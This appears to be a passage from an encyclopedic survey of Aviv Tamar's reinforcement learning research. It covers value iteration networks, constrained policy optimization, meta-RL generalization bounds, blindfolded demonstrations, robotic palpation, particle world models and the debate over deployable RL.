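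With 10,000 training mazes rather than 25,000, the gated network's lead over the VIN widened to 97.8% against 90.3%, although Lee and colleagues had expected the VIN's built-in structure to help most when training data was scarce. They concluded that a good planning network does not need that structure, but acknowledged that training problems might be hiding its benefits. The gated network still passes information across a map through repeated local updates, so the result is evidence against the exact value iteration formula more than against iterative planning.

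A second criticism concerns the filters. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) notes that convolution makes the transition probabilities the same everywhere on the map. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) identifies a problem with the resulting assumption that every action is possible in every state. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that a retested VIN often got trapped in local minima of its value function and stopped moving.

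Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, addressed both problems. Their network, DT-VIN, calculates separate transition weights for each cell from the map, so a wall can block a move. It also has a new training rule. If a path is 50 steps long, 50 rounds should be enough to find the first move, so the rule measures errors at selected layers from the 50th onward as well as at the end. This gives the early layers of a very deep network a clearer training signal. Success rates depended heavily on the length of the shortest path:

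| Maze and path length | VIN | Gated network | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35, up to 100 steps | 68.4% | 95.7% | 100% |
| 35×35, 100–200 steps | 0% | 0.4% | 99.99% |
| 35×35, 200–300 steps | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| 100×100, up to 600 steps | 45.1% | 75.7% | 99.98% |
| 100×100, 600–1,200 steps | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 steps | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

The original VIN's failures are consistent with the 2016 results, which came from maps with scattered obstacles and much shorter routes. These failures show that a large K is not enough, because Wang and colleagues tried VINs with up to 600 layers on the 35×35 mazes and none could handle paths of more than 100 steps. DT-VIN needs more computation, and its training rule requires knowing the length of the shortest path.

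A conventional algorithm supplied those lengths, and when the map is known, it can solve any of these mazes exactly. A learned planner is more useful when the map has to come from images. Wang and colleagues also tested that case using first-person views from a 3D game, and DT-VIN again did best.

The gap between reacting and planning persists in recent work. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a reactive navigation policy succeeded in 70.3% of mazes on its own and in 98.8% when given directions from A*, a conventional path-search algorithm. This supports the 2016 diagnosis but also shows that the planner need not be part of the neural network.

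### Constrained policy optimization

An RL agent normally has complete freedom to experiment while it learns, which is unacceptable for a factory robot that could injure someone. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a paper Tamar and Abbeel co-wrote, keep safety separate from reward. The agent receives a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state. The problem is to

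maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total discounted cost and d is the limit.

A simpler approach is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, but the right weight is hard to guess. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

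Constrained policy optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps. It first runs the current policy, πₖ, and estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward or cost it brings than the policy's average from the same state. The new policy is the one that solves this problem:

- Maximize the average reward advantage.
- Keep J_C(πₖ) + (average cost advantage)/(1 − γ) at or below d, where γ is the discount.
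- Keep the average KL divergence from πₖ, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, at or below a small number δ.

The limit on change is necessary because the estimates come from states that the old policy visits. A very different policy would reach other states, where the estimates could be badly wrong.

Even an exact solution to this problem can break the cost limit, but only by a bounded amount:

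J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the excess is at most about 1.27. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to about 140, which is uninformative if the cost is at most 1 per step, because the discounted total then cannot exceed 100. A similar bound limits how much reward an update can lose. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that never breaks the limit or lowers the expected return, provided the first policy is within the limit. They did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

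The algorithm Achiam and colleagues ran is a further approximation, which treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy and estimates everything from samples. It checks each proposed step against those estimates and shrinks the step if necessary. If no allowed step can bring the cost back under the limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. For most tests, they also added the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost as a safety margin.

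They tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every task. A competing method, which gradually adjusts the weight on the cost, usually ended up within the limit but sometimes exceeded it during training. These results are averages over five or ten training runs, and the reported cost mostly includes the safety margin, so they do not show that every policy during training was safe.

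A limit on average cost can also allow rare runs with very high cost. With a limit of 1, CPO would accept a policy whose cost is 100 in one run out of 100 and zero in the rest. *TRC* (2023) instead constrains CVaR, the measure from Tamar's doctoral work. At the 1% level, this policy's CVaR would be 100. More recent work, including *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), still builds on CPO.

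### Learning with several agents

When several agents learn at once, each one faces an environment that keeps changing as the others change their policies. Lowe, Wu and colleagues, including Tamar, Abbeel and Igor Mordatch, addressed this in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) by giving each agent two networks, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the agent's return and, during training, receives the observations and actions of all the agents. The actor chooses actions using only its own agent's observations, so the critic is not needed after training. Because each agent has its own critic, the method also works when agents compete. In one test, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. The listener reached the right one 84% of the time, compared with 32% when each critic received only its own agent's information.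 The critic's input grows with the number of agents, so Lowe and colleagues suggested limiting each critic to nearby agents, but left that for future work.

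## The Technion group's work on generalization and robotics

A value iteration network can cope with a new map because it takes the map as input. But often an agent can't observe what has changed and has to find out by acting, as when a robot learns the weight of a box only by lifting it. In a December 2021 talk, Tamar described the problem as "How can an agent learn to quickly perform well in an unknown task?" and called it the basic question in RL (Bar-Ilan University, *Generalization in RL*, 2021).

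His usual framework is meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent on many tasks so that it quickly does well on a new one. It is also called Bayesian RL, because the agent starts with a probability for each possible task and updates it from experience. Suppose the reward in the five-cell corridor is at cell 1 or cell 5 with equal probability, and the agent starts in cell 2. The best plan is to check cell 1 and, if it is empty, walk to cell 5. This gives an expected return of about 0.83, against 0.67 for checking cell 5 first. The agent must step left on its first visit to cell 2 and right on its second, so its policy must depend on what it has seen. A policy with the highest expected return across the possible tasks is called Bayes-optimal.

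### The BAYES-RL grant

The European Research Council has funded much of this work since April 2022 through a project called BAYES-RL. Its overall aim is for robots to handle varied objects reliably in everyday human settings. CORDIS's *Deep Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a progress report on the European Union's research portal, lists four objectives:

- Train neural networks to represent what a robot does not yet know about its surroundings.
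- Extend Bayesian RL to larger problems using deep learning.
- Explore safety certificates for deep RL. The term usually means formal guarantees that a learned policy stays within safe limits.
- Build a practical method for robots that manipulate objects, and test it on real ones.

By September 2024, the project had produced 15 publications. The report highlights the first theory of how many training tasks meta-RL needs, a way to represent images as sets of objects, and the finding that agents trained to explore do better in unfamiliar environments. It gives no results on safety certificates, which were planned for the third year. The three recent papers described below all acknowledge the grant, but none provides such a certificate.

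### A bound on the loss in new tasks

The group's theoretical work on generalization began shortly before the grant with *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021), which considers an agent that trains on N randomly drawn tasks and then faces another task from the same source. The paper measures loss by regret, the average extra cost compared with the Bayes-optimal policy.

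The policy that performs best on average across the training tasks can fail badly on new ones. In the group's example, each task has a hidden binary code, which the agent sees one digit at a time with occasional errors, and the right final action depends on the code. There are 1,024 possible ten-digit codes. If all are equally likely, a random sample of 1,024 training tasks misses about 37% of them, and the agent may choose the wrong action when given one of the missing codes.

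The proposed remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty to discourage extreme solutions. At each step, the penalty is λ times the length of the vector of action probabilities. With two actions, that length is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and about 0.71 for one that chooses by coin toss. The agent therefore spreads probability across actions unless favoring one improves its performance on the training tasks enough to outweigh the penalty.

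Regularization makes the learned policy stable: removing one training task changes it only slightly. Tamar and colleagues proved that the regularized cost rises at least in proportion to the square of the distance from the best policy. With N training tasks, removing one changes the average cost by about 1/N, so the best policy can change only slightly. Earlier stability proofs relied on convexity, a bowl-like shape that MDP objectives lack.

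With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

regret ≤ 2λT + 2κ/(λN) + (4κ/λ + 3CT) √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where κ = 2D²C²T²|A|

T is the number of steps, C is the largest cost per step, and |A| is the number of actions. A larger λ makes the policy more stable but moves it further from the lowest-cost policy, which is why there is a first term.

D limits how much more likely any sequence of events can be in one task than in another under the same policy. The bound requires D to be finite, but D is infinite in the noise-free corridor with a reward at one end or the other, because an agent that reaches cell 5 gets a reward in one task and never in the other. Adding a little noise to every outcome makes D finite, but D can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. If single-step probabilities differ by up to a factor of 2, D can reach 1,024 after ten steps, and the bound contains D squared.

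A second version avoids D when the number of possible tasks is finite and each has probability at least P:

regret ≤ 2λT + √( C²T²/(2Nδ) + 24C³T³|A|/(δλNP) ), ignoring exponentially small terms

With ten steps, two actions, costs of at most 1, and P and δ both equal to 10%, the regret can never exceed 10. Even with the best λ, the bound drops below 10 only at about 650,000 training tasks. A cruder bound, based on counting all possible policies, would need roughly 14 trillion tasks with five states and two cost levels. The improvement is huge, but 650,000 tasks is still impractical. If each task has a probability of at least 10%, there are at most ten tasks, and a few hundred samples would almost certainly include them all, so the agent would already have trained on the "new" task.

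The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum of the regularized problem, which Tamar and colleagues acknowledge is intractable even for medium-sized problems. It explains why regularization can help, but its guarantee does not cover neural networks trained in practice.

### Blindfolded demonstrators

A policy that explores has less to memorize about each training task than one that goes straight to the goal. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to behavioral cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy recorded human demonstrations. They hid part of the scene from the demonstrator, who then had to search for a solution. They still trained the network on the full images, and they gave it a memory so that it could copy a search that depends on earlier steps.

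One test used mazes from Procgen, a set of video games that generates new levels automatically. Twenty volunteers needed an average of 28.6 steps when they could see the full maze and 51.6 when they could see only a small circle around their character. The network scored 6.37 on new mazes. Reaching the goal is worth 10 points, so it solved about 64% of them.

| Source of demonstrations | Runs | Total steps | Training mazes | Score on new mazes |
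|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 100 | 3.35 |
| People with a full view, more runs | 4,608 | 115,290 | 100 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded people | 2,000 | 103,238 | 100 | 6.37 |
| RL agent, from an earlier study | 15,385 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 4.46 |

The second row is an important control because blindfolded runs are longer and so provide more data. A similar number of ordinary steps barely helped.

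The other test was on a real robot arm that had to fit pegs of various shapes into matching holes. Software masked the hole in the demonstrator's camera view, so the person had to turn the peg until it fitted. In one experiment, the team trained on only two shapes, with 400 demonstrations for each kind of view, and also tried random noise in place of the mask:

| Demonstrator's view | Successful demonstrations | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
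|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The gains on new shapes are large, but the robot test has weaknesses that the maze test does not. The researchers gave the demonstrations themselves, knowing what they hoped to find. For some shapes the blindfolded demonstrations were more than twice as long, and only the maze test controlled for the number of steps. More exploration also did not always help. The heaviest noise produced more varied movement than the lightest, but the demonstrations were worse and the robot performed worse.

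Zisselman and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap between the copied policy and the best policy for each task. The part of the bound that concerns new tasks grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal state, a measure of how much that state reveals about the task. Halving I therefore reduces this part as much as doubling the number of tasks. Other terms cover training errors, the number of demonstrations per task and any suboptimal actions by the demonstrator, so blindfolding the demonstrator doesn't help if it ruins the demonstrations.

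The proof assumes a demonstrator who always acts the same way after the same history, a network able to represent that behavior, and a finite set of actions. A robot arm moves continuously, so the theorem does not cover the peg test. The team measured exploration rather than I, and found that blindfolded demonstrators turned the peg through about 25% of a full circle on average, compared with 14% for the others. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the technique than for the formula.

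The main practical limit is that each kind of task may need its own blindfold. The demonstrator does not explore if too little information is hidden, and moves almost at random if too much is. How to find the right amount is an open question.

### Learning what is inside a soft object

Palpation is examination by touch, as when a doctor feels for a lump in a breast. Rimon, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Artificial Palpation*, treated it as a problem of inference, since each press reveals a little about a hidden structure. Their system works in three steps:

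1. A robot presses a touch sensor into the object at many points, and a neural network condenses the sequence of positions and forces into a single vector.
2. A second network uses this vector to predict the force at any position, including ones the robot has not yet pressed. Training the two together requires no images, and the predictions are accurate only if the vector captures something about the object's structure.
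3. A third network learns to turn the vector into a picture of the lump, using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans as the correct answers.

The team built artificial breasts from silicone and gel, with interchangeable parts that allow more than 1,150 combinations. The lumps were 8 to 14 mm across. The robot pressed each of about 550 combinations 110 times, taking 20 minutes per combination. The team obtained MRI images for almost 200 bodies, partly by rotating scans digitally.

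| Method | Error in lump size | Error in lump position |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average | 51.9% | 12.1 mm |
| Image from a conventional map of forces | 46.6% | 5.3 mm |
| Image from the learned vector | 23.0% | 2.4 mm |
| Size and position predicted directly from the vector | 10.5% | 2.9 mm |

The last row shows that the vector contains more information about size than the image network extracts.

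With half of the robot touch data and half of the MRI scans, the images had an F1 score (a measure of pixel accuracy, up to 100%) of 65.3%. Adding the rest of the touch data raised the score to 72.7%, while adding the rest of the scans instead raised it to 74.5%. Using all of both gave 74.4%. Touch data, which costs far less than MRI scans, can therefore make up for most of the missing scans, though adding only the scans worked at least as well.

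Rimon and colleagues also asked 16 people to feel an object and judge whether the team had swapped its lump for a larger one. Over 63 trials, people detected 62% of the enlargements and raised false alarms 32% of the time. The system detected 82% and raised false alarms 19% of the time, although a human finger's sensing points are almost a hundred times denser.

This is still far from a medical test. Real breasts contain ducts and blood vessels that the artificial ones lack, and the team scanned only the inner part of each object and predicted a single flat slice. Rimon and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to people. The work also addresses only half of the Bayesian RL problem, because the vector summarizes what the robot has learned so far, but the robot presses in a fixed pattern rather than choosing where to press next.

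### Predicting video as moving objects

A robot that could predict the consequences of its actions could plan in new situations. In *Latent Particle World Models*, Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make such predictions from video. Their latent particle world model (LPWM) describes a frame as a set of particles, each with a position, size, depth, transparency and appearance, plus one particle for the background. It learns to do this without labels, by reconstructing the frames. Most video models instead divide each frame into a fixed grid of patches, regardless of where the objects are.

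The model must also handle events that the current frame does not determine, such as one video game enemy turning left while another jumps. Earlier models summarized all the changes between two frames in one code, which made independent movements hard to separate. LPWM gives each particle its own code, called a latent action. During training, one part of the network infers these codes using the next frame, while another learns to predict the range of likely codes from past frames alone. To generate a video, the model samples codes from that range, moves the particles accordingly and draws the result, so different samples produce different plausible futures.

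Daniel and colleagues compared LPWM with a patch-based model of the same design and number of parameters. The scores are Fréchet video distances, which measure how far generated videos are from real ones, so lower is better:

| Videos | Patch model | LPWM |
|---|---|---|
| Sketchy (robot arm) | 140.06 | 85.45 |
| BAIR (robot arm) | 164.41 | 163.91 |
| Super Mario Bros | 277.41 | 195.95 |
| LanguageTable (robot arm following instructions) | 26.78 | 15.96 |
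| Bridge (robot arm following instructions) | 146.85 | 47.78 |

The advantage is clear on four sets of videos and negligible on BAIR.

To control a simulated robot, the team trained a small extra network to translate latent actions into robot commands. Given a picture of the goal, LPWM predicts a few steps toward it, the robot carries out the translated commands, and the process repeats. LPWM succeeded 92.7%, 74% and 62.1% of the time at pushing one, two and three cubes to their targets. EC-Diffuser, an earlier object-based method that Tamar co-wrote, reached 94.8%, 91.7% and 89.4%, although it used a separate policy for each task. In a scene with drawers and buttons, LPWM beat the best competing method on two tasks (100% to 84% and 89% to 61%), but lost on a third (6% to 81%) and failed completely on the two hardest.

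LPWM needs videos with little camera movement and recurring kinds of scenes. It also does not predict rewards, so using it for RL rather than imitation is left for future work.

### The case for deployable RL

Tamar's applied work extends beyond robotics. DOTE, a system for directing traffic in wide-area computer networks, won a best paper award at the networking conference NSDI in 2023, and a version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, according to his *Publications* page. He has also co-written papers on vulture-inspired gliding and attacks on blockchains.

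Practical use is the theme of his most outspoken piece. Mannor and Tamar (2023), in *Towards Deployable RL*, argued that the field was full of hype and that, apart from solving games, RL was not living up to expectations. They blamed five habits:

- Researchers tune methods to particular benchmarks, and it is unclear what practical value a higher score has.
- They concentrate on learning from fewer interactions, when engineering time, testing and debugging often matter more.
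- Theorists study small, finite problems and worst cases that have little to do with real systems.
- Comparisons between algorithms also reflect differences in computing power, tuning and prior knowledge.
- Papers almost never report failures, so one impressive experiment can make a problem look solved. Their example of an unsolved problem was the Procgen maze.

They used no examples of other people's work and admitted their own mistakes. Their complaint about theory could apply to Tamar's 2021 bound, which assumes finite states and has exponential constants.

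Mannor and Tamar mainly proposed replacing benchmarks with challenges, meaning problems worth solving whatever the method. Researchers would get credit for contributing a challenge, and papers would have to show measurable progress on one and report how much computing they used, like a weight class in boxing. Theory would address specific challenges. Researchers would also develop reusable designs for testing, debugging and maintaining RL systems. Mannor and Tamar urged reviewers to ask how a paper brings the field closer to real-world impact.

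Other researchers had similar concerns. Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) wrote in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* that most deep RL models had yet to pass the test of real deployment. *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023) reports that research paid little attention to deployment. Mannor argued in his essay *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?* that defining the right problem usually takes more ingenuity than finding the best algorithm.

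Some benchmarks do address deployment. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* presents a set of test environments built around nine obstacles to practical use.

*On RL Stagnation*, a blog post written in reply, disputes the diagnosis. It argues that uneven resources and weak experiments affect other fields just as much, so they can't explain why RL in particular seems slow. Instead, it attributes this impression to people judging RL by discoveries such as new strategies in Go, while being satisfied when other systems match human performance. The post also defends basic research on algorithms and points out that the proposed challenges face a practical problem, because companies may gain more by keeping their data and simulators private than by sharing them. Mannor and Tamar suggested partnerships with industry but did not explain why a company would give up that advantage.

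Later developments have weakened Mannor and Tamar's view that RL was uneconomical to deploy. RL has become a standard part of training large language models, a use their essay did not discuss. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) also describe deployed agents that keep receiving feedback, in areas such as recommendations, ride-sharing and coding assistance. They object that most agents stop learning once deployed, which is close to Mannor and Tamar's concern about what happens to a system after training.

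Mannor and Tamar also favored solving concrete problems over large-scale training of generalist agents, which they considered at an early stage. The 2024 progress report on BAYES-RL acknowledges that industrial labs had since obtained promising results in robotics by collecting many human demonstrations and using simple imitation. The project's response was to adapt Bayesian RL to large public collections of robot data.

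Searches for public statements by Tamar on AI risk or governance found none.
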